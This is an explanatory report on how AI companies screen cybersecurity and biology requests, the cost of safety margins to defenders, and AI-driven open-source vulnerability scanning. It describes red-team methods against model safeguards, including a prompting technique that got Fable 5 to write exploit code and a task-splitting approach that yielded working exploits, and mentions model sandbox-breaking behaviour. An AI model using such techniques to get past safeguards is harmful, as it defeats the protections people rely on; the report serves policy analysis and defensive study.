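# What defenders would lose if AI help with cybersecurity were restricted as tightly as AI help with biology

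## How AI companies restrict biology and hacking requests

AI companies limit what their language models will help with in fields where an answer could lead to serious harm, such as biology and computer security, but the limits differ by field. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, blocks most professional biology research on its strongest public model. Its rules for computer security are looser, and the same model still helps with much routine defensive work. Security rules as tight as the biology rules would hinder attackers, but they would also take help away from defenders, who find and repair weaknesses in software before somebody abuses them. How much defenders would lose depends on what they use AI for and how the blocking works.

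### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

Suppose an online shop shows customers their past orders at a web address that ends in the order number. The site checks that the visitor has logged in, but not that the order is theirs. Anyone with an account can change 1041 to 1042 in the address bar and read a stranger's name, home address and purchases. The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone make software do what its owner does not allow.

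A researcher who suspects the flaw might open two accounts of her own, place an order with each, and try to read one order from the other account. If she succeeds, she has a proof of concept, a minimal demonstration that the vulnerability is real. The test harms nobody, and the shop's programmers can rerun it later to see whether their fix works. A thief would write a short program that tries every order number and saves whatever comes back. That program is an exploit, meaning code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability to gain access or cause damage. The patch, the change to the software that removes the vulnerability, might be a single line that checks whether the visitor's account owns the order.

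Researchers who find a flaw in someone else's software usually tell its maintainers privately and publish only after a fix exists or a deadline has passed, a practice called coordinated disclosure. Attackers can use a published report, or even the patch itself, to learn where to look on machines that have not yet been updated. AI has shortened the time they need to exploit a disclosed flaw. Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* that Anthropic's restricted model Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed vulnerability in the core of the Windows operating system.

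In the shop example, the thief's program differs from the researcher's demonstration by little more than a loop. Many security requests are dual-use, meaning that their answers help both legitimate and malicious users. The shop's own programmers might ask a model to find the flaws in their code, and a thief with a copy of that code could make the same request. Anthropic considers all security capabilities dual-use under some circumstances.

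Biology has the same difficulty. Anthropic gave two examples in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against, and the scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, began by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

### How a company screens a request

Anthropic says it trains its models to decline dangerous requests. Users can sometimes get round that training with a jailbreak, a way of prompting that bypasses a model's safeguards, so Anthropic also adds checks outside the model.

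The most important safeguard is the classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how the company's staff build one. They write rules that sort uses of the model into three groups: prohibited, clearly permissible, and a middle group that may be legitimate but is also relevant to the threat. They then use the rules to generate artificial requests and answers of each kind, and train the classifier on them. For hacking requests, Anthropic now uses four categories, ranging from prohibited to benign.

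Running a full check on every request would be slow and expensive, so Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, has a two-stage check for cybersecurity, according to the article *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. A lightweight detector monitors the model's internal activity on every request and sends anything suspicious to a second model, which evaluates both the input and the output. The check covers everything the model reads, including files, search results and connected tools, so a user can trigger a block without typing anything unusual.

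When the classifier flags a request, the company can refuse it or use a fallback, which sends the request to a less capable model. Anthropic's strongest public models, the Fable series, use fallbacks. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (IntuitionLabs, 2026) describes how these worked, based on Anthropic's help pages as of September 2026. Biology requests went to Opus 5 and offensive hacking requests to the older Opus 4.8. The user saw a notice and a label naming the model that had answered, and the conversation stayed on the weaker model until the user switched back. Users could choose to have the conversation pause instead. With a fallback, the user loses only the difference in capability between the two models, which may not matter for an easy question but may matter a great deal for a hard one.

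The last layer is a set of slower monitoring systems that review past conversations. They use more computing time than a live check allows, which makes them more accurate, but the user already has the answer by then. Anthropic uses them to find jailbreaks and to estimate how many harmless requests its classifiers block by mistake. This kind of monitoring was presumably the basis for a report the company published in September 2026. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, described the five cases in that report, in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons.

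### The safety margin

No classifier separates harmful from harmless requests perfectly, so a company has to choose between blocking more harmless requests and missing more harmful ones. Anthropic chooses the first, deliberately blocking a band of requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin. The invented figures below show the effect for 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful.

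| Safety margin | Harmful requests blocked | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Moderate | 95 | 5 | 900 |
| Wide | 99 | 1 | 4,000 |

As the margin widens, the classifier blocks far more harmless requests for each additional harmful one it stops. Moving from no margin to a moderate one stops 15 more harmful requests and blocks 800 more harmless ones, or about 53 for each harmful request stopped. Moving from moderate to wide stops only 4 more harmful requests and blocks another 3,100 harmless ones, or 775 for each. The harmful requests that get past a moderate margin are the ones that look most like ordinary work, so a classifier can catch them only by blocking a lot of ordinary work too.

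A wide margin also limits the harm from many jailbreaks. These jailbreaks move the boundary between allowed and refused requests only a little, so the user gets material that was probably harmless anyway, while the dangerous material is still blocked.

In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Claude Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one instance, to write code demonstrating an exploit. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic took the model offline for more than two weeks. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that the technique had unlocked only routine defensive work. The company still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during everyday coding and debugging.

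Companies can avoid part of this trade-off by building a classifier that better distinguishes harmful from harmless requests. If the harmless blocks in the bottom row fell by 85%, from 4,000 to 600, and the classifier still caught 99 harmful requests, the company would lose no protection. Anthropic tried something like this for biology in the summer of 2026, after a launch with a very wide margin.

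### From narrow to broad limits on biology

The first biology classifiers on Claude were narrow. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections its policy requires once a model can significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this and applied the protections as a precaution. The live classifiers at first covered only biological weapons. They mainly targeted long, repeated assistance with a weapons project, since single facts that anyone can look up add little to the danger. Anthropic expected the classifiers to mistakenly block only a narrow range of uses.

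Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for everyone on 9 June 2026, with strong safeguards. It released the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, as Mythos 5, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. On Fable 5, Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries and sent them to Opus 4.8. The Verge tested Fable 5, and *Anthropic最强AI模型Claude Fable 5拒绝回答基础生物问题* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, summarised the results. Fable 5 did not explain cell membranes, mitochondria, messenger-RNA vaccines or the causes of hay fever, though it sometimes answered "What is DNA?". Opus 4.8 could answer nearly all of the blocked questions. Fable 5 answered questions about chemistry and computer security noticeably more often.

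Anthropic reported in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that safeguards fired in under 5% of sessions. That average includes everyone who used the model to write code or draft letters, while a biology teacher would have been blocked all the time.

Anthropic said Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Such a person can present a dangerous task as ordinary research, and the result could be catastrophic. Anthropic therefore started with a very broad block, which it planned to narrow later, because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months.

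Anthropic narrowed its biology restrictions on 7 August 2026. It had rewritten the classifier's rules to spell out which harmless uses were allowed, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In its tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable 5 could now interpret lab results, discuss symptoms, teach biology and give doctors more support. The reduction therefore mostly helped patients, students and clinicians. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, and Anthropic acknowledged that the model was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development.

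The update also suggests that biology had caused a much larger share of fallbacks on the Claude.ai chat site than in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. IntuitionLabs reported Anthropic's figures for fallbacks of every kind, which fell by 67% on the chat site but by only 17% in Claude Code. If biology fallbacks dropped by 85% in both places and nothing else changed, biology had caused about four fifths of all fallbacks on the chat site and about one fifth in Claude Code. Programmers were mostly hitting other blocks, and cybersecurity is the most likely candidate.

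### What applies to the newest models

Later versions have kept the line Anthropic drew in August. When Fable 5.1 came out in September 2026, *Made with Fable 5.1* confirmed that requests about life sciences research and development would still go to Anthropic's Opus models. The same release loosened the cybersecurity rules, allowing Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities but not to develop exploits for them. Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) described strong safeguards in both fields and directed organisations doing biomedical research to apply for Mythos.

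The arrangement depends on the fallback model being clearly weaker in biology, and the gap has become small on at least one task. One of Anthropic's tests is to design new proteins that bind to a chosen target, an early step in making many drugs. *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% on this test and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards switched off, scored 82.6%. Anthropic has also tightened safeguards on the Opus tier. Opus 5.5 notifies users that it has stronger safeguards because it is more capable. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), on the research blog bede.im, describes Opus 5.5 refusing a question about preparing clinical samples that Opus 5 had answered.

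OpenAI also restricts help with biology on its general models. In its description of the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI concedes that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers" with beneficial aims. Its main access scheme for biologists covers its "mainline models" as a group, which presumably includes the newest, GPT-6.2. The terms do not list which topics each version blocks.

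### Access for vetted life scientists

Both companies offer professionals vetted access, which means they loosen their safeguards for users whose identity and work they have checked. The idea dates from the introduction of the classifiers. In 2025 Anthropic could already exempt organisations from certain classifier actions once it had verified their legitimacy, their basic security and their record of following its rules.

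Anthropic's current scheme is the Life Sciences Verification Program, which it developed with the US government. Members can use Mythos, Opus and Sonnet (a smaller Claude model) with safeguards that permit more biology. The other safeguards stay on, so a vetted biologist gets no extra help with hacking. By the start of September 2026, Anthropic had enrolled only its first participants, and entry was still by invitation. By November it had expanded the programme and was taking applications. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to monitor for misuse. It is also introducing a system that runs the monitoring on storage the customer controls.

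OpenAI gives biology researchers access in several ways. Its special access programme serves selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. A separate model, GPT-Rosalind, provides its strongest biology capabilities. For the mainline models, organisations apply through the form *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. Applicants must prove who they are, which organisation they belong to and that they may act for it, and their research must fit that organisation's mission. The approved uses are broad and include vaccine and drug development, genomics, public health, biosafety and supervised teaching.

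The conditions resemble those of a laboratory licence. OpenAI's terms address channels for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders, and a named person who oversees access. The customer must report any suspected unauthorised access within 24 hours and must cover third-party claims if someone uses the access in breach of the terms. OpenAI can suspend access at its discretion without a refund. A university or drug company can meet such terms with its existing staff, but a researcher working alone has no organisation to name on the form.

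## What a biology-level rule would block, and how to count the loss

Anthropic's limits on biology have changed since Fable 5 came out, so a cybersecurity rule "as strict as the biology rule" could take any of three forms.

- Version A blocks nearly the whole field, textbook questions included, as Fable 5 did with biology at launch.
- Version B answers basic questions but blocks professional work that could also help an attacker. Biology moved to this version in August 2026.
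- Version C is version B plus vetted access, which Anthropic now offers to some biologists.

With the same fallback as on today's Fable models, "blocked" means that the strongest public model does not answer, though a weaker one may.

### Four categories of cyber use

To work out what each version of the rule would block, we need a list of security tasks. Anthropic published one in July 2026, when it explained which requests Fable 5's classifiers should catch.

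| Category | Examples | Treatment on Fable 5 in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware, sabotaging power or water systems, hiding from antivirus software, moving stolen data out of a network | Blocked |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, security tests of industrial control systems, finding flaws that other available models cannot find | Blocked |
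| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly reachable systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can find, testing encryption protocols | Many requests allowed, a large fraction blocked |
| Benign | Secure coding, fixing known flaws, analysing logs, responding to attacks, taking malware apart to see how it works, teaching | Allowed, apart from mistaken blocks |

Anthropic prohibits the activities in the top row because they are far more useful to attackers than to defenders. It concedes that defenders regularly use some of them, such as techniques for evading detection, but blocks them anyway because they are so common in real attacks.

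High-risk work is harder to judge. In a penetration test, a specialist attacks a client's systems with permission, to find the weak points before a criminal does. The test differs from a real attack only in who carries it out and who authorised it, and a classifier cannot verify either from the text of a request. Anthropic said it would block this work until it could better limit access to people it knew to be legitimate.

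The limit on finding flaws depends on what other models can do. Fable 5 could look for vulnerabilities that other widely available models could also find, but Anthropic aimed to block it from finding the very complex ones that usually only top experts identify. This limit changes over time. In December 2021, a model able to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software, would have given an attacker something no other tool offered. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same ability would give an attacker nothing new.

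This limit hurts defenders in one way, by withholding findings they cannot get elsewhere. Anthropic cites the security community's long-held view that finding and responsibly disclosing flaws helps defenders more than attackers. But that view applies only when the finder discloses the flaw, and a criminal who finds it first will keep quiet about it.

Version A would block all four categories. Version B would block every category except the benign one, which would stay mostly open. Version C would reopen the two dual-use categories to vetted users.

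### How the rule has loosened since mid-2026

For part of the summer of 2026, public access to Anthropic's strongest model came close to version B. Anthropic had designed Fable 5's classifiers to cover offensive tasks in general as well as exploits. When Anthropic ran its cyber tests with the fallback switched off, the classifiers kept the model from making any progress. They also caught ambiguous requests, such as Anthropic's example of looking for vulnerabilities. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) described Fable 5 as blocking dual-use cyber work. The restrictions were looser than version A because basic security questions got through more often than basic biology questions.

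Defenders have therefore already experienced part of the loss, but they would probably lose more under a lasting rule. Fable 5 was open to the public for three days in June and then for two months before its successor arrived. During those two months, Anthropic released Opus 5 with nearly the same safeguards but let all Opus 5 users search source code for vulnerabilities. Other companies' models also remained available. If every leading company had adopted the same rule, defenders would have had fewer alternatives.

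Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, brought the same change to the Fable series. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), anyone may use it to find vulnerabilities in source code, the text that programmers write, but not in compiled programs, the machine instructions that customers receive. Anthropic reasons that a person who has the source code is more likely to be responsible for it, while attackers often have only the compiled version. It accepts that some people have innocent reasons to examine compiled programs. A hospital checking the software in a device it has bought, for instance, may have only the compiled version. This distinction appears to have replaced the older test of what rival models can find, at least for source code.

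Anthropic said the new cyber safeguards blocked 60% fewer harmless requests by mistake, and users of Claude Code would see about 60% fewer interventions per session. Part of that drop came from permitting vulnerability discovery, so it does not all reflect a more accurate classifier. Penetration testing, exploit generation and scanning compiled programs stayed blocked.

The remaining blocks still measurably reduced performance. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, but on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Fable scored 55.8% and Mythos scored 60.9%. Anthropic says that handing tasks to weaker models probably lowered Fable's score. On offensive cyber tests, the classifiers were triggered so consistently that Fable performed almost identically to its fallback model, Opus 4.8.

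*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2, the newest model, still blocks penetration testing and exploit generation. But in early testing it produced about 60% fewer cyber blocks than Fable 5.1, and about 40% fewer biology blocks. If the drop in cyber blocks is comparable to the earlier 60% reduction, Fable 5.2 blocks about a sixth as many cyber requests as Fable 5 did in the summer. This is only a rough estimate, because Anthropic measured the two reductions on different sets of products. It suggests that returning to version B would take more away from defenders now than it would have in August.

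Professionals can also apply for looser safeguards. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page updated in October 2026, describes three levels: Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. Anthropic and the US government together review every applicant for the highest level. Cybersecurity therefore already has the vetted access of version C and a public rule looser than version B.

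### Five hard cases

The table applies each version to five people with legitimate reasons to ask for help. The entries for versions A to C extend the biology rules by analogy, since no company has announced such rules for cybersecurity.

| Request | Today | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A maintainer scans her project's source code for flaws | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed after vetting |
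| A developer needs a proof of concept to test a patch | Sometimes allowed | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed after vetting |
| A responder pastes in logs from an attack | Mostly allowed | Blocked | Allowed unless the logs look too much like an attack | Allowed after vetting |
| A student asks how a buffer overflow works | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| A hired penetration tester probes a client's network | Blocked unless vetted | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed if the firm has approval for client work |

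The maintainer's situation would change most from today. Under version B, she would lose a use that Anthropic now lists as open to everyone. Under version C, she could regain it by applying, since the current programme accepts independent maintainers as individuals if they have a paid plan, but a volunteer who looks after a small library in the evenings may never apply.

How much the model can help the developer depends on what the developer needs to demonstrate. When the testing company Gray Swan attacked Fable 5.1's safeguards with an automated system, the model identified known flaws in single files of code and sometimes wrote inputs that demonstrated them, which Anthropic permits. Gray Swan did not obtain a working exploit. An input that crashes a program is often enough to test a patch, but some flaws cause no crash, and the developer then has to show what an intruder could do. The help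 page warns that the classifiers may interrupt this kind of exploit validation.

The responder may also find that Anthropic's classifiers interrupt work Anthropic means to allow. The July list classes log analysis, incident response and taking malware apart as benign, but by October Anthropic was telling ordinary users that the classifiers might interrupt malware analysis. Logs from an attack contain the attacker's commands, which can set off a classifier. A wider safety margin would cause more of these interruptions, even if the written rule still permitted the work.

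The student asks about a buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold and overwrites the memory next to it. Textbooks have explained this for decades. Version A would block the question, but the weaker model would answer it about as well, so the student would lose almost nothing.

The penetration tester could get help only under version C, and with conditions. Anthropic's programme covers work on an organisation's own code and systems. A firm that wants to use it for clients must apply separately for each service it offers, and the clients may receive only finished results, such as a report. A freelancer can apply only for Defense Access, but simulated attacks seem to belong under Red Team Access, judging by the names of the levels, and that level is open only to organisations.

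### Other proposals for drawing the line

The AI security company Irregular has published two proposals for sorting requests by more than their topic. In 2024, *Navigating Dual-Use* proposed five responses to a risky request: allow it, allow it and monitor the user, allow it after some form of verification, refuse and monitor, or refuse. Irregular recommended verification for dual-use techniques above a certain level of difficulty. It reasoned that undergraduate-level techniques are easy to find anyway, and that most people who need expert techniques work for organisations that can prove who they are. Irregular also suggested considering a vulnerability's age. A company might refuse to write exploits for a newly published vulnerability but allow them for an old one that most systems have patched.

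The company's later proposal, Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome*, starts from an experiment with two prompts that asked for the same actions, extracting secret credentials from a cloud system and deleting its audit logs. Three leading models refused one prompt and complied with the other, solely because the stated purpose differed. Irregular therefore wants companies to ignore stated purpose and rate the technical content as low, moderate or high on five scales:

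- how much of an attack the answer would carry out
- how much harm could follow
- how much expertise the answer demonstrates
- how much it would improve the user's defences
- how often legitimate users make such a request

A company can then turn the ratings into a rule. Irregular's example of a highly restrictive rule allows only requests with low offensive risk and at least moderate defensive benefit. Irregular expects such a rule to block many useful defensive requests. It would probably block the maintainer's scan if her code runs on many machines, because a flaw in that code could do a lot of harm. It might even block the student's question, because answering it does little to protect any particular system.

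Irregular's method rates each request separately, but an attacker can split a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces. The testing company Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours trying this on Fable 5.1. In ten sessions, its testers obtained pieces that Anthropic's policy allows, such as fixes, tests for those fixes and explanations of a type of flaw. Four of the sessions led to a working exploit, each time with a weaker model's help. To stop this technique, the classifier would have to block those pieces too, and a company could use that to argue for something close to version A. But the pieces are ordinary defensive work, and Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable results without Fable's help.

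The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, says in its report on managing cyber risk that companies must weigh the benefits to defenders when they decide which safeguards are sufficient, but it does not prescribe a particular rule. It lists vetted access as one measure but warns that people can fabricate credentials, that affiliations change, and that smaller organisations may lack the staff to meet strict requirements. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) likewise rejects reliance on any single measure, whether restricting knowledge or vetting users. OpenAI argues that no system can be guaranteed to prevent all misuse without severely affecting defensive work.

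These proposals include defensive benefit as a factor, but none provides a way to add it up. Irregular's scales also omit whether the defender could get the same help elsewhere, which can greatly change the size of the loss.

### Counting the forgone benefit

The forgone benefit of a rule is the defensive value lost after subtracting what defenders recover by other means. For each task, multiply three quantities, then add up the results:

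forgone benefit = sum over tasks of (value × share blocked × share not recovered)

The value is the worth of the defensive work done with the strongest model's help. It can be measured in money, hours or flaws fixed, as long as every task uses the same unit.

The share blocked is the part of that value that the new rule would stop and today's rules do not. An unvetted user who wants an exploit would lose nothing under version B, because Fable 5.2 already blocks the request, but a vetted penetration tester would lose a great deal, because version B has no vetted access. The share has to be measured by value rather than by number of requests, since a rule that blocks one request in twenty could still remove most of the value if that request would have uncovered a serious flaw.

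The share not recovered is the part of the lost help that defenders don't replace with a weaker model, another tool or their own labour, and it varies widely between tasks. In a test in Anthropic's *System Card* that involved looking for flaws in open-source software, Mythos 5.1 found at least a crash in 78.7% of trials and the weaker Opus 5 in 79.4%. In a test that involved turning known Firefox crashes into working exploits, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 98.0% of trials and Opus 5 in 52.4%. A defender who had to use Opus 5 instead of Mythos 5.1 would have lost nothing on the first test and almost half of the successes on the second.

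Vetting also causes delay. Anthropic aims to answer applications for vetted access within seven business days. That is soon enough for a penetration test planned for next month, but too late for a responder who applies during an attack.

Suppose a small software company gets $100,000 a year of security value from AI, and version B takes effect. All the figures are invented.

| Task | Value of the work | Share blocked | Share not recovered | Loss |
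|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding vulnerabilities | $40,000 | 90% | 50% | $18,000 |
| Testing patches | $20,000 | 60% | 75% | $9,000 |
| Analysing attacks | $30,000 | 20% | 25% | $1,500 |
| Training staff | $10,000 | 0% | 5% | $0 |
| Total | $100,000 | | | $28,500 |

The rule blocks work worth $54,000, and the company recovers $25,500 of that by other means, leaving a loss of $28,500. Patch testing accounts for almost a third of the loss but only a fifth of the value, because the company has no good replacement for it. If version A blocked everything and the last share stayed the same for each task, the loss would rise to $43,000, with training contributing only $500 of that. Under version C, the loss could fall close to zero if the company passed the vetting, and would stay at $28,500 if it did not.

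Adding up the value of each blocked task works only if those values do not overlap. Defenders can't patch a vulnerability that nobody has found, so a rule that blocks both finding and patching it prevents only one repair. An estimate should count each prevented repair once, at the step where the rule stops the work.

The forgone benefit, $28,500 in the example, is much smaller than the $100,000 value of total usage. Counts of defenders who use AI, or of the requests they send, don't measure how much defenders would lose. The forgone benefit also leaves out the damage from attacks that a rule prevents. If version B spared this company $40,000 in such damage, the company would come out $11,500 ahead, but if it spared only $10,000, the company would be $18,500 worse off.

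## Finding vulnerabilities in open-source code

Most modern software contains open-source code, which anyone may read and reuse. A flaw in one popular component exposes every product built on it, and the component's maintainers are often volunteers. Since early 2026, companies and independent researchers have used AI to report thousands of flaws in such code. Restricting AI help with cybersecurity as tightly as help with biology would stop part of that work. How much protection users would lose depends on how many of the reported flaws are real and serious, and on whether attackers would have found them too.

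### How an agent searches a code base

An agent is a model that works in a loop and can use tools, for instance to read files and run programs. Suppose a maintainer points one at a small library that opens image files. The agent first works out what each part of the code does and which parts handle data from outside. It then chooses a target, such as the decoder for an old image format that few people still test. After reading the decoder, it hypothesises that the code reserves memory for the number of colours stated at the top of the file, but copies however many colours the file contains. To test this, the agent makes a file that states 16 colours but contains 5,000, and opens it in an isolated copy of the program. If the program crashes, the agent triages the flaw by checking whether an outsider could get such a file into the program, whether the maintainers already know about the flaw,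 and how much harm it could do. It then writes a report.

Commercial tools follow roughly this sequence. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes software that maps a code base, runs several copies of Claude to scan it, sorts their findings and drafts reports. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes Codex Security, a tool that lists the likely threats to a code base, explores ways to attack it, tests suspected flaws in isolation and proposes patches for a person to review.

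An older automatic method, fuzzing, feeds a program junk data until it crashes. Google fuzzes its Chrome browser with a system called ClusterFuzz, which also rates the severity of the flaws and files the reports (Herr, Schneier and Morris, *Taking Stock*, 2017). But a fuzzer that looks for crashes would miss the online shop's missing ownership check, because the shop keeps running normally while it shows a stranger's order. An agent can notice when code doesn't match its comments or a technical standard. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the data-transfer tool curl, lists this among the advantages of AI scanners in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026).

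Version A of the rule would stop the search at the first step, and version C would let vetted users complete all five steps. The table compares version B with the current rule on Fable 5.2 for a user without vetted access. The entries for version B are inferred from the July categories.

| Step | Fable 5.2 today | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping the code | Allowed | Allowed as ordinary programming help |
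| Choosing targets | Allowed for source code | Probably blocked once the user asks where an attacker would start |
| Forming a hypothesis | Allowed for source code | Blocked |
| Reproducing the flaw | Crashing inputs mostly allowed, working exploits blocked | Blocked |
| Triage | Allowed | Allowed for a flaw that somebody has already reported |

Users find nothing new if the rule stops them at the hypothesis stage. If it stops them later, when they try to reproduce the vulnerability, they can report only an unproven suspicion, which maintainers have good reason to leave until last.

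In May 2026, OpenAI limited help with reproducing known flaws to vetted defenders. It published the answers that three versions of GPT-5.5 gave when asked to demonstrate a published flaw. The standard version either flagged the request or offered substitutes, such as a program that checks whether the vulnerable release is installed. The version for vetted defenders wrote a working demonstration but declined to run it against a live system. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gave to a smaller group, helped with that too.

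### What the scans have found

Much of the public evidence comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started on 7 April 2026. About 50 partner organisations used Mythos Preview, an early version of Anthropic's restricted model, to scan their own software, while Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing into its three levels of vetted access, Todd reported in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. The partners would therefore keep their access under version C and lose it under version B.

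By 22 May, the model had flagged 23,019 suspected vulnerabilities in the open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical, the top two grades of severity. A critical flaw typically lets an attacker run any code on the victim's machine. Outside security firms, or in a few cases Anthropic's own staff, checked 1,752 of the 6,202. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and confirmed 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. If the same share of the unchecked findings were confirmed, the scan would have found nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws by that date.

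One of the vulnerabilities was in wolfSSL, a library that billions of devices use to encrypt their connections. The flaw would have let an attacker forge the certificate that proves a website's identity, making a fake bank site look genuine to a visitor's browser.

Together, the partners reported more than 10,000 high or critical flaws in the first month. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. Its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Outsiders cannot check most of these counts, because the partners repair their own software without publishing each flaw.

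Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic says this was over ten times as many as Mozilla had found in Firefox 148 with the older model Claude Opus 4.6. The comparison is suggestive but not controlled, because the two searches covered different releases and Anthropic doesn't say how much time or computing power went into each. The gap also overstates what Mozilla would lose if it had to use a fallback model today, since the current fallback models are much stronger than Opus 4.6.

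Even with Opus 4.6, Anthropic had found more than 500 vulnerabilities in open-source software by February 2026, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic adds AI vulnerability scanning to Claude Code*. More recently, Ticong (2026), in *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code*, reported on a search of 25 projects. Some of the 493 issues were protections that had silently stopped working, and some led to fixes in OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to remote machines.

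CyberGym tests whether an agent can reproduce known vulnerabilities. In scores published by OpenAI, an updated version of its vetted model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, reached 85.6% and the ordinary GPT-5.5 reached 81.8%, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model*. The best models scored less than 20% at the start of 2025, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Finding unknown flaws is harder, but OpenAI's tools have done that too. Stenberg credits Codex Security and two other AI scanners, AISLE and Zeropath, with prompting between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl in under a year, even though the curl team had already fuzzed the code for years.

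### The queue behind the headline figures

Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) listed 37,966 candidates as of 2 November. A candidate is any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produces, counted before anyone reviews it. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, about 17%, and judged 94.2% of those valid. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to 680 projects, and maintainers had patched 629. The number reported was up from 1,596 findings to 281 projects in May, when Coopersmith (2026) shared the first figures with a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

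Checking possible vulnerabilities takes far longer than finding them. The outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but maintainers had received only 1,862 of them. Some of the other 4,147 were duplicates or already known, but Anthropic says it has not had the capacity to report many of the rest. Maintainers received a further 3,225 findings without an outside check, in some cases because they had asked for all findings.

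When the queue is this long, one more suspected flaw helps little until somebody has time to examine it. Defenders who scan other people's code in bulk would therefore lose less at first under version B than the discovery counts suggest. A team that scans its own code would lose more, because it can examine a finding the same day and does not have to persuade anyone else to act on it.

Anthropic could also keep scanning open-source code for maintainers under any version of the rule, because a limit on users' requests need not apply to the company's own work. In October it launched OSS Scanner, a free service that periodically scans the projects of maintainers who sign up and sends them the results.

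### How many of the findings are serious

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the vulnerability-data company VulnCheck, has audited Anthropic's public records several times. In September 2026, he compared the severity ratings of findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers had rated 51.3% that way. The true gap may be wider, because maintainers' ratings usually come from the security notices they publish (Anthropic, 2026, *About this dashboard*), and a maintainer who dismisses a finding has no reason to publish one.

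In a November follow-up, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity also questioned the validity rate, which had risen from 90.8% to 94.2% since May even though Anthropic had by then marked 1,654 findings as duplicates and withdrawn another 419. Anthropic had not responded to a request for comment when Poireault (2026) covered the audit in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

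The German technology site KIberblick replied in *Glasswing* (2026), pointing out that the rate covers only the findings that outside firms reviewed, and that Anthropic openly counts duplicates as valid, along with real bugs that maintainers choose not to fix. So the figure is accurate for what it measures, but it does not measure how many new and useful discoveries Claude has made. KIberblick agreed with Garrity about severity and noted that Anthropic acknowledged complaints from maintainers about inflated ratings. Both critics have a stake in the subject, since VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and KIberblick runs its own AI search for flaws.

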